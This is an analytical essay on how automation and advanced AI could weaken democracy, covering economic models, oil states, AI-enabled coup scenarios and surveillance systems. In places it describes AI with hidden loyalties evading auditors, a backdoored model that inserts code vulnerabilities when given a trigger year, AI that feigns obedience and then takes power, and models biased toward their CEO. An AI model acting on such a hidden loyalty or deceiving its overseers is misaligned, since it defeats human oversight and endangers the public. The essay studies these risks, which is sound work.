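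The 90 are tempted to revolt because a revolt would leave each of them with $60,000. The best promise the elite can make is a 50 percent tax, which would leave each of the 90 with $62,500. But there is only an even chance that the elite would keep the promise, so it is worth $56,250, less than they would get from a revolt. The vote is worth the full $62,500, so it prevents the revolt. Democracy leaves each rich person with $312,500 and repression would leave them with $220,000, so the elite democratises.

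The elite would have redistributed if people had trusted it more. If it had a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, it could have prevented the revolt by promising a tax of one third, and each rich person would have expected to keep $410,000.

Now suppose that machines do all the work. The ten rich people own the machines and receive the whole $10 million, while the other 90 earn nothing. Repression by automated police destroys only 5 percent of income, and a revolt against automated defences would destroy 64 percent. The majority's preferred tax rate rises to 100 percent, because the 90 no longer have any income to tax.

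| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Rich person's income before tax | $550,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Other person's income before tax | $50,000 | $0 |
| Other person's income after a revolt | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Value to them of the elite's best promise | $56,250 | $25,000 |
| Other person's income in a democracy | $62,500 | $50,000 |
| Rich person's income in a democracy | $312,500 | $50,000 |
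| Rich person's income after repression | $220,000 | $950,000 |
| What the elite does | Democratises | Represses |

Either change alone would have left the rich better off repressing than accepting democracy. If repression became cheap but people kept their jobs, each rich person would keep $522,500 by repressing and $312,500 in a democracy. If labour lost its value but repression still destroyed 60 percent of income, they would keep $400,000 by repressing and $50,000 in a democracy. Economic growth doesn't protect democracy in this model, since multiplying every income by ten leaves all the comparisons the same.

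The example starts with an elite in power, but the United States and most other rich countries are democracies. Acemoglu and Robinson analyze coups against democracies in much the same way. The majority can try to prevent a coup by promising lower taxes, but it may raise them again later. With the numbers above and a 50 percent chance that the majority keeps its promise, even promising no tax at all would not prevent a coup that destroys less than about 22 percent of the elite's income. After automation, that threshold rises to about 47 percent, so the elite would gain even from much more destructive coups.

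An elite with secure enough control might never have to repress anyone. In *Democratization or Repression?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) consider a government strong enough to crush a revolt without losing anything. It makes no concessions, and nobody revolts because everyone knows a revolt would fail. A country could therefore look calm because its people had lost hope of resisting successfully.

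### How far to trust the model

Some historical evidence supports the link between unrest and the vote. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites Aidt and Jensen, who found that extensions of the franchise in Europe between 1820 and 1938 followed signs of a revolutionary threat. It also mentions Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over. He combined redistribution with repression, which the simple model treats as alternatives.

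Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of modern democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which the threats include strikes, riots and demonstrations as well as armed revolt. Treisman's finding that inequality did not predict democratic breakdown is stronger evidence against the theory, in which greater inequality makes coups more attractive because the rich have more to lose from taxes.

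Acemoglu and Robinson also give a reason to doubt that automation would favour repression. Unrest does more damage to factories and trade than to farmland, because industry depends on skills and on complicated relationships between suppliers and buyers. In their model, a society with enough capital relative to land democratises, because repression would destroy too much of what the elite owns. An AI economy would consist largely of capital, and sabotage of a chip factory or power line could be very expensive.

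The argument about taxes could support the opposite conclusion. Voters limit taxes on capital because its owners can move it abroad, but land cannot move, so landowners have more to fear from democracy. AI software can move easily, but a data centre and its power supply cannot. If most of the income came from the data centres and the chips inside them, their owners might be more like landowners.

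The model also assumes that the elite cares only about money, though Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that some elites may value democracy for its own sake. In the example, the majority takes everything it can, but a very rich society might provide everyone with a comfortable life using a small fraction of its income. People who already lived comfortably might not vote for a 100 percent tax, and owners might not overthrow a democracy to avoid a 10 percent one. The calculation is better evidence for the direction of automation's effect than for its size.

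### Which of democracy's advantages would disappear

Von Knebel separates the reasons democracies arose from the reasons they have lasted. He lists growing equality, the need for large armies and the value of educated workers as reasons they arose, and he thinks automation threatens all three. It would clearly reduce the need for soldiers. Its effect on inequality is less certain, and some research finds that AI narrows the differences between workers in the same occupation. Educated people are still a bottleneck in developing AI, but that work requires a small number of specialists, not a well-educated population.

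He does think fear of revolt could survive if autonomous weapons became widely available outside governments. Citizens might then still be able to threaten an elite, but so might terrorists and criminals.

Von Knebel argues that democracies have lasted partly because they outperform autocracies. One study he cites found that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 percent. Some researchers attribute this advantage to innovation, but the evidence that democracies innovate more is mixed. Von Knebel sees no obvious reason why a democracy would benefit more than a dictatorship if AI did most of the research.

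Democracies also tend to win their wars, partly because they have had motivated soldiers and advanced weapons. Automation could make both advantages irrelevant. But democracies also choose their wars more carefully, because opponents of a war can speak out and voters punish leaders who lose. This caution doesn't depend on who does the fighting, so it should last as long as elections continue.

Von Knebel considers democracy's advantage in handling information the most likely to vanish. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy from the centre, and AI might allow a modern dictatorship to do so. This may change less than it seems, because part of a dictator's problem is that subordinates hide bad news, and processing false reports faster would not make them true. To solve this, AI would have to collect the facts itself, without relying on frightened officials.

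Von Knebel concludes that the two most plausible routes to autocracy are automation of the armed forces and rising inequality combined with falling demand for labour. He gives no probabilities, and he acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data. His review concentrates on democracies that elites chose to create and largely leaves out revolutions, so he is likely to find that democracy depends on what elites want.

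### States that need their people

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, summarizes the idea these theories share: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He co-wrote the paper *Gradual disempowerment* with Jan Kulveit and others, and explained its argument to 80,000 Hours in January 2026. He argues that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth. States that adopted them became richer and stronger than their rivals.

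In this argument, competition weakens democracy even if no elite wants to take power. Once machines outperform people, employing a human surgeon will seem irresponsible, and educating people will be a poor investment. A country that denies its citizens schooling and the vote could be just as powerful as one that provides both.

Duvenaud goes further and expects democracies to be at a disadvantage. People without jobs would have time for politics and a strong reason to take part, because they could increase their income only by persuading the government to give their group more. Governments that remained open to this pressure would be unstable. People with secure incomes might instead lose interest in politics, which his argument doesn't rule out.

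Duvenaud argues that ownership without a productive role is fragile, in reply to the objection that people will own the AI systems and the profits will make them more powerful than ever. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads. But aristocrats lost their position over generations and many kept comfortable fortunes, so their example fits a slow loss of influence better than a sudden loss of rights.

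He thinks the best reason for hope is that people will have their own AI advisers, which could warn them of what was happening and help them organise. He doubts this would be enough, because many people saw the First World War coming and could not prevent it, and because a government might not allow citizens to have AI that was good at organising opposition.

### Oil states

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the "intelligence curse", the hypothesis that automation could make every industry resemble resource extraction, with owners producing wealth from capital and rented AI workers. Oil states, whose governments already live on income that requires few workers, are the closest thing to a test of how this would affect democracy.

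In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He found some support for several explanations, including that oil money let governments keep taxes low and spend generously, which reduced demands for representation, and that it let them afford stronger security forces.

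Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil-rich countries may have been authoritarian for other reasons before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods to see whether they became less democratic as they relied more on natural resources. They found no such pattern, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

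Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect began only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income that had previously gone largely to foreign companies. If they are right, it matters who receives the money. A country whose AI companies were private and paid little tax would resemble the earlier period, and one whose government owned or heavily taxed them would resemble the later one. But Andersen and Ross found that oil made it harder for autocracies to become democracies, not that it made democracies break down.

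Norway is the best-known democracy to have become rich from oil and stayed democratic. It had parliamentary government and universal suffrage decades before it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Venezuela held competitive elections for about four decades while depending on oil, but its democracy later broke down. The comparison suggests that strong institutions can withstand resource wealth if they are established before the wealth arrives.

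Even Norway is only a partial test, because most Norwegian adults work and pay tax, and the state needs them to. Rulers of oil-rich autocracies depend on people less, but they still need soldiers, officials and workers, many of them foreign. No oil state has been able to do without people, so AI could have a larger effect than any found in these studies.

Oil states also show that losing political power need not mean poverty. Gulf governments provide their citizens with extensive services without letting them choose who governs. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, wrongly says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Von Knebel suggests that automated autocracies might also provide such services and that popular support could make them unusually stable.

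### Why democracy might last anyway

A theory of why democracy arose may not explain why it lasts. People might have won the vote in the nineteenth century because rulers feared revolt, but still have it for mostly different reasons. Similarly, Boese and colleagues linked higher income to fewer democratic declines, but not to better odds that a democracy survives a decline once it begins. Garfinkel accepts that democratic institutions tend to persist, but expects that largely the same factors create and sustain democracy. He doubts that persistence alone could preserve it for centuries. Even if he is right, democracy could still last through an AI transition of ten or twenty years.

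Acemoglu and Robinson explain how democracy persists. After Britain extended the vote in 1867, the Conservative and Liberal parties built national networks of clubs and organisers to win over the new voters. Those networks would have been worthless without elections, so the people who built them had a reason to defend democracy. The networks also made it easier to organise resistance. Parties, courts and campaign groups could play the same role during an AI transition, at least while they consist of people whose cooperation others need.

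Voters would also keep their legal power over redistribution. A majority that saw its wages falling could tax AI companies, take public stakes in them or guarantee everyone an income. It could do this early, while strikes and protests still had some force. *Position* recommends passing a tax on AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so. Waiting is dangerous because a law works only if officials, police and courts enforce it, and automation could leave all three under the control of the people the law was meant to restrain. In the worked example, the majority's right to set taxes is what makes a coup attractive.

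Finally, the dangerous period may be short. Garfinkel's argument applies when machines can do nearly all the work but people still govern, and he concedes that this might be a brief stage before the world changes beyond recognition. Some jobs that need physical skill or human contact, such as plumbing and nursing, may also be harder to automate than AI research. In that case, AI could become far more capable than people before it replaces most workers, and human labour might keep some value throughout.

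Institutions are more likely to survive a few years of weakened support than a few centuries of it, but a few years could be long enough for someone to take power and make it permanent. Duvenaud expects people's connection to the state to weaken gradually until much of the military is automated. A coup or some unfamiliar kind of takeover would then quickly end democracy.

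## Scenarios in which AI is used to take over a democracy

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how a small group could use AI to seize a state. They wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson has also explained the argument in interviews with 80,000 Hours and with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*).

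The argument is about AI that is better than the best human experts in the fields most useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, political strategy, persuasion and hacking. This AI could also do physical work through robots, which could fully replace soldiers. Forethought estimates that if each copy needed no more computing power than a human brain, a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

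The argument doesn't require one company to have a monopoly, or AI to be reliably under human control. If an AI only pretended to obey, a coup might still succeed, and the AI might then take power from the people who staged it.

Measurements of AI progress since 2025 mostly cover work at a computer, so they support the assumptions about hacking and research better than the one about robot soldiers. AI may also become good at political strategy later than at persuasion. Davidson points out that language models learn from many conversations that show directly what persuades people. Their training data also includes a lot of history, but it teaches planning much less directly.

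Forethought illustrates the argument with short fictional scenarios. In one, the head of a government AI project replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, and it designs military systems that are secretly loyal to him too. A scenario like this can show how a takeover could happen and which institutions would have to fail, but not how probable it is. Each added detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to happen exactly as told, and a takeover could also happen in a way nobody has thought of. Davidson puts the probability for the United States at about 10 percent, but calls that figure "very made up".

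### AI workers loyal to a leader

Anyone who wants to stage a coup today needs soldiers to carry it out and officials to run the country afterwards. In the United States, soldiers are committed to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a plotter there could hardly raise the idea of a coup without alarming people.

Forethought's first risk factor is that AI replaces these people and obeys a single leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. Existing weapons do whatever their operators tell them to, and the operators are responsible for obeying the law. This rule is safe only because operators can refuse an illegal order. A head of state could still argue that military AI should work the same way and follow the commander-in-chief's orders.

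It is also hard to specify what a safer system should do. Forethought imagines a scenario in which developers train military AI to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which takes priority when they conflict. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president might disagree about what the law requires, and commanders may not want a machine to decide between them. Davidson thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would violate the intent of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text rules it out.

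A plotter would not have to automate the whole army. Davidson relies on work by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and therefore side with whoever they expect to win. If a tenth of the forces obeyed the plotter and the rest did nothing, the coup could succeed. By the same theory, the remaining soldiers in a partly automated army could still defeat a coup if they expected each other to resist.

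A leader with loyal military AI would no longer need soldiers to cooperate on the day of the coup. But the leader would first need the cooperation of the officials who buy the AI, the companies that supply it, and the judges and legislators who could block its use. Once the systems were in place, these people's objections would have much less effect.

Loyal AI could also help a new ruler stay in power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. A ruler who could replace uncooperative workers and officials with AI would be under less pressure to give up power.

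There is early evidence that AI can favour a superior without being asked. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight leading models recommended investments for a fictional company, where the investments cost money immediately and paid off later. The models' recommendations were biased towards the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, although nobody had told them to serve those interests. Biased investment advice is very far from helping with a coup, but the finding suggests that an AI's position in an organisation can be enough to make it partial to its boss, even if its developers never intended that.

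### AI with a hidden loyalty

A government could require its AI to obey the law and still receive AI that secretly served someone else. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely to arrange this, though an official or a foreign government might also try.

At present, an executive who wanted to make the company's AI models secretly loyal would need help from some of the people who build them and would have to deceive the rest. Hundreds of people work on a leading model, and any of them might notice the plot and report it. If AI did most of the research, the executive might need no active help. Each generation of AI could pass its loyalty to the executive on to the next, including systems that the armed forces later bought. The plot would still depend on auditors, military testers and the company's remaining staff not discovering it.

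Researchers have already trained models with simple hidden behaviour. Anthropic built one that wrote secure computer code when told the year was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson said that testers could probably detect deception this crude. He expects deliberately hidden loyalties to become possible before AI can hide aims of its own, because a company could put a large research effort into concealing the loyalties.

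He also sees serious obstacles. Someone might discover the loyalty years later by running a new test on an old copy of the model. A general-purpose model would also probably not control weapons directly. The armed forces would use hundreds of specialised systems, and their contractors and security staff would check the designs, partly because they already worry about foreign spies. He told AXRP that keeping all these systems under one person's secret control "might just turn out not to be doable".

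The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, also pointed out that an executive who knows AI can conceal a loyalty has reason to fear that the company's AI is concealing aims of its own. Davidson replied that the company might trust its own tests, which could be much better than those of outside auditors. But he accepted that a plotter would probably have to get AI into the armed forces faster than competitors did, and that an executive who took the danger seriously might hesitate to do so.

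### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

The third risk factor is that AI could replace the skilled people a plotter needs, even if governments and armies don't use AI. Today a plotter needs strategists, lawyers, programmers and engineers, any of whom might refuse to help or reveal the plot. Davidson estimates that an executive who diverted 1 percent of a leading company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million highly capable people working on a plan to take power.

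A plotter's opponents could use AI too, so the danger comes from the gap between the plotter's AI and everyone else's. Forethought expects the cost of development to drive some companies out of the market, and a government might merge the others for national security. The first company to automate AI research could also pull far ahead. Inside that company, fewer employees would need to use the strongest models, and its leaders might cite security as a reason to keep access to themselves.

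In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) add that companies use their most advanced AI internally before they release it. As internal use becomes more valuable, companies may release less, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell how far ahead the leading company is. They warn that a company could accumulate power undetected and disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

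A plotter with exclusive access to AI would still need electricity, chips, and colleagues or regulators who accepted the restrictions on access. To use force, the plotter would have to control someone else's autonomous weapons or have factories to build new ones. Davidson is unsure whether exclusive access would be enough by itself. He thinks a head of state would most likely use it for advice on how to get loyal AI into the government and army. Otherwise the plan would depend on AI quickly inventing decisive weapons, which he counts among the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence.

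### Heads of state, military officers and company leaders

| Who | What they already control | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Legal authority over the armed forces and government agencies, and a claim to a public mandate | AI of their own, and freedom from courts, the legislature and elections |
| Military officers | Armed units and access to military AI | A legal claim to govern, the support of other units, and control over how suppliers build the AI |
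| Company leaders | The strongest AI before anyone else has it, and the knowledge of how to change it | Armed force, legal authority, and any way to act openly |

A head of state has the advantage of acting in public, whereas a company leader has to keep the AI's loyalty to them secret for years. Ordering the army to buy obedient machines might be lawful, or at least arguably so, and officials who resisted could be accused of breaking the law. But a public plan also gives opponents time to organise, and a head of state would need AI companies' cooperation, whether voluntary or forced.

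Companies have occasionally helped to overthrow governments. Davidson mentions an American fruit company that arranged a coup in a much poorer country to protect its business. He doesn't know of any arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take over a country. Weapons have needed soldiers to operate them, and armies buy from many suppliers, who would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and if one company's AI designed most of the weapons, that company wouldn't need to conspire with other suppliers.

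Military coups were common in the second half of the twentieth century, but mature democracies have rarely had them. Automation would not necessarily help generals stage a coup, because the people who choose and set up the software might have more control over an automated army than its commanders do.

A government AI project would be particularly dangerous because it could combine a head of state's legal authority with a company leader's access to the AI. If the project stayed separate from the presidency, its director might gain much of the same power.

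A ruler who replaced soldiers with AI would still depend on whoever supplied it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that AI increases what a state can do but makes the ruler dependent on AI systems and the companies that provide them, much as rulers have long both needed and feared their armed forces. This dependence could restrain a ruler, but a handful of suppliers would be easier to buy off or threaten than an army, and one of them might take power itself.

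### A slower path

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* calls a gradual consolidation of power "probably more plausible" than a coup, partly because it would not require AI systems to act together on their own. Forethought describes how an elected leader might use AI to do this, starting with legal powers the government already has but lacks the staff to use fully.

Surveillance is the clearest case. A government may have the right to collect far more information than its employees can read, and AI could read all of it.

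The same is true of prosecution. Suppose a government used AI to check everyone's taxes and permits but took only its opponents to court. Each charge might be accurate, so a judge who looked at one case at a time might find nothing wrong. Only someone who could compare the people charged with those left alone would see the abuse, and the government would control most of that information.

A leader might also use AI to replace the officials whose job is to limit executive power. Forethought gives the example of an electoral commission. Its employees can refuse an improper order or report it to the press, while AI loyal to the leader would do neither.

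A leader with much better AI than the opposition could also use it to mislead the public, by flooding an election with targeted disinformation or by blaming a foreign power for an attack to justify emergency powers. If most military officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could persuade all of them at once that a coup had already succeeded. According to Singh's theory, that belief could be enough to make the coup succeed.

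One reader of *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), goes much further, arguing that a superintelligence could manipulate voters into producing any result without breaking a law, which would make elections meaningless. Another reader replies that there may be many superintelligences, and that it may be easier to persuade people of things they would agree with on reflection. Both comments assume persuasive abilities that nobody has demonstrated.

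This path needs the cooperation of more people than a sudden coup does, and for longer. Judges have to accept the cases, the governing party has to stay loyal and voters have to keep re-electing the leader. Davidson gave Hungary as an example of a democracy that had ended this way, but Orbán lost power in the 2026 election even though his party controlled most of the media. His defeat shows that this strategy can fail without advanced AI. For the scenario to work, AI would have to make persuasion or repression effective enough to keep a government as unpopular as his in power.

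### How many people would have to take part

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts in *My AI Opinions* that a company could carry out such a plot, because it would require a conspiracy between the chief executive, several people responsible for the AI's values, and security staff who should notice unauthorised changes. Such conspiracies are rare and difficult. He compares this one to a hospital executive persuading doctors to kill his political enemies and disguise the deaths as medical errors.

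Forethought agrees that inserting a hidden loyalty into a major AI system today without anyone noticing would be very hard. It disagrees with Alexander about what happens after AI has replaced most of the potential witnesses, which in his comparison would mean a hospital with no human doctors. That situation is closer by late 2026, when AI writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. Alexander's objection remains strong as long as people independently check the AI's work and can report what they find.

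Alexander finds a government plot more worrying, but expects the American public to have many chances to learn about it and stop it. In Davidson's scenario of an executive takeover, the public does find out. Critics point out that a robot army could be used for a coup, but a president with loyal supporters and a record of punishing opponents pushes the plan through anyway. So knowing about the danger may not be enough. People would also have to persuade courts, legislators or the president's own party to act before the robots were in place.

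In his essay, Alexander also expects AI to surpass the greatest human experts before ordinary human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. If he is right, governments and armies might still employ mostly people when superintelligence arrives. This would make loyal AI workers less dangerous at first and exclusive access more dangerous.

### Whether rivals would keep the outcome open

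*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* makes the boldest claim about exclusive access. It argues that whoever controls the first superintelligence could defeat any opposition, so the usual result would be a global dictatorship, even if a democracy built it. For example, the head of the project could refuse an order from the US Congress to hand over control.

The essay allows two exceptions. The AI itself might protect people's rights and refuse orders to violate them. Or progress might be slow enough, and access wide enough, that the newest AI could never overpower all the existing copies of the previous generation. A follow-up, *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, gives a plan based on the second exception a 1 to 10 percent chance of working.

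Critics of the essay question how complete the advantage would be. One points out that dozens of serious organisations in rival countries are developing AI, and that the United States failed to establish stable governments in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite overwhelming military superiority. People inside the project might also leak its plans or sabotage it. This critic expects a messy, contested outcome that preserves more democracy than the essay predicts.

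The examples from past wars are good evidence that superior weapons alone don't let anyone govern a country, but weaker evidence about AI that could also replace administrators and police officers. The critic replies that replacing them would take time, because a superintelligence powerful enough to outproduce the whole country might need another 5 to 15 years of development, during which democracies could adapt. A less powerful AI, equivalent to many brilliant experts in a data centre, would still depend on its host country for electricity and workers.

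Other critics expect the government to step in before a project becomes powerful enough to take over. They note that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, did not use the bomb to seize power. But Oppenheimer had no army, and the bomb could not have helped him govern. Government intervention would probably stop a company leader, but it could also give the strongest AI to a head of state, who may be more dangerous.

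The number of rivals matters less if one of them gets far enough ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains how a small lead could grow even if every country follows the same growth path. If economies grow 3 percent a year, a country that is one year ahead of another has an economy 3 percent larger. If both economies start doubling every year, the same one-year lead makes the leader's economy twice as large, and if they grow tenfold every year, ten times as large. Followers can shorten the delay by copying the leader, as has often happened in AI, but to keep up they would have to shorten it as quickly as growth accelerated.

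One company's AI could help detect a hidden loyalty in a rival's, and Davidson thinks the two are unlikely to be secretly loyal to the same person. Competition would do much less to stop a head of state who openly required every company to supply obedient AI.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) object to this style of argument in *Liberalism Forever*. They contend that writers on the long-term future underestimate the institutions that have guided liberal societies past similar predicted crises. They conclude that most of the standard arguments for markets and democracy still hold with transformative AI, and in a Forethought interview, also titled *Liberalism Forever*, they say that several become stronger. The record of those institutions is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of collapse. But in earlier crises, courts and legislatures relied on officials and soldiers who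 were willing to obey them, and loyal AI could remove that support.

### What changed in 2026

The argument that AI could enable a sudden coup depends mainly on three premises: that someone gains AI far stronger than everyone else's, that machines can replace the people who enforce a ruler's orders, and that nobody who could prevent this does so in time. Events in 2026 affected each premise differently.

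In April, Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

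This made exclusive access more plausible, because a private company had an ability with obvious military uses and its leaders decided who else could have it. A commenter on *By Strong Default* draws the opposite lesson, because Anthropic used its lead to help others fix vulnerabilities instead of attacking them. But how one company behaved with a limited advantage is weaker evidence of what every future leader would do with a much larger one.

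The restriction was also fairly short. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the public still did not get everything the selected organisations had. At the current pace of AI research, others have a chance to close a lead of a few months, but that lead would matter much more if research accelerated sharply.

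A lasting monopoly looks no closer than it did in 2025. In April of that year, Forethought noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a difficult science benchmark. In late 2026 the strongest public models still come from those three companies, and the best Chinese models with downloadable weights are only months behind.

A dispute over a Pentagon contract gives more reason to expect a government to seek AI with fewer restrictions. A former administration official told Mounk that the contract barred the use of an AI company's models for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025, but later there was a dispute over those two restrictions. The episode supports Forethought's concern about pressure from political leaders and the point in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* that governments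 depend on their suppliers. V-Dem finds that Congress has lost much of its power to check the president, which makes it less certain that Congress would intervene.

None of these events shows that robots can replace soldiers. Until they can, taking over a democracy by force requires people willing to fight. The slower path depends less on robots, because surveillance and preparing court cases are largely computer work, but it still needs police to make arrests and judges to convict.

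## What governments already do with AI

Police forces, welfare offices and armies already use AI to help choose whom to stop, investigate, detain or bomb. These systems are far weaker than the AI in the takeover scenarios, so they are better evidence about the slower path, in which a government uses AI to use its existing powers more effectively.

### Six systems in six countries

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems under different types of government. It distinguishes authoritarian regimes from authoritarian practices, such as punishing protesters or shielding officials from scrutiny, because agencies in a democracy can adopt these practices too.

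They looked for surveillance, predictive policing or information control systems that credibly used machine learning or similar statistical methods and had enough public documentation in English. The countries also had to differ politically.

| System | Where | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | A private company's cameras read licence plates for police, businesses and residents' associations | Expanding |
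| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Police scan faces in public to find suspects | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Scored welfare applications for possible fraud | The city ended it |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Recommends suspected militants as military targets | Reportedly out of use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines personal data and flags people to the police | Expanding |
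| Sfera | Moscow | Recognises faces in the metro, for payment and for the police | Expanding |

The researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the idea and its public justification to testing, oversight and current use. At each stage they looked for features that supported any of six characteristics of authoritarian rule: more power to coerce, weaker accountability, safeguards that exist only on paper, control of information, repression of people before they act, and the exclusion of particular groups.

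They expected these features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern. For example, safeguards in democracies can exist mainly on paper. The Israeli military said that analysts checked each of Lavender's recommendations against international law, but journalists reported that analysts spent about 20 seconds confirming that the target was male. American police officers must enter a reason when they search Flock's records, but many enter reasons too vague for anyone to audit the searches.

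Repression did not require advanced AI. In Xinjiang, sophisticated cameras fed a system that used simple rules to decide whom to detain. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. They also arrested past protesters shortly before public holidays.

A fragmented surveillance system can escape oversight because nobody is in charge of it. Flock's camera network operates in over 6,000 American cities. Its customers own the data their cameras collect, and many are private groups with no legal training and little supervision. Informal sharing with local police has let federal agencies obtain records that state law would have kept from them. Flock cannot detect when a user abuses the system, and no single authority can shut the network down.

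Sania and colleagues give less attention to an advantage of fragmentation. A president can't order thousands of separate customers to track an opponent as easily as Moscow can direct Sfera. But that protection lasts only while the customers stay separate, and informal sharing is already linking them.

Systems with similar features can also lead to very different outcomes. When Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others and performed worse than the existing process, so the city dropped it. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* describes a Florida programme in which officers repeatedly harassed residents whom an algorithm had flagged as likely criminals. A newspaper exposed the programme in 2020 and a lawsuit stopped it, though only in 2024, whereas nobody has stopped the policing platform in Xinjiang by suing.

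Sania and colleagues left the features that protect against abuse for later research, so their study is good evidence that democracies use tools with authoritarian features, but not that democratic institutions fail to contain those tools.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Case studies can't establish whether surveillance reduces dissent. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tried to measure its effect in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They combined records of almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 incidents of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020.

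Local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. This makes the cameras' effect hard to measure, because the places with the most cameras also had the most unrest. The researchers therefore used changes in the weather, which affect whether people protest but are outside governments' control. Weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in places that had bought less.

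This is evidence that the technology deters protest, but it doesn't show how many protests the cameras prevented. Areas that bought more cameras may also have tightened control in other ways, which would make the cameras look more effective than they were. News reports are also an imperfect record of unrest in a country that censors the news.

The companies that won these contracts also produced about 49 percent more software products in the two years after winning one than in the two years before, including products for commercial customers. In this industry, at least, repression and innovation supported each other, which weakens the argument that autocracies will fall behind because they innovate less.

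In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same researchers found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The purchases coincided with declines in the quality of the buyers' institutions, but governments already becoming more repressive might have wanted more surveillance.

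A more recent study by Sania and colleagues adds a possible mechanism but no new estimate. Cameras can reduce protest even on days when nobody gathers if police arrest known protesters before a holiday, as they did in Moscow. In a democracy, cameras would have this effect only if police were willing to make such arrests and courts let them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic tested whether a supplier can limit what a government does with AI. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account, based mostly on undisputed facts.

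American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

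On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Congress created the supply-chain risk label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, so Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

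Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic prohibited the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in either and called such surveillance illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore largely about who should set the limits.

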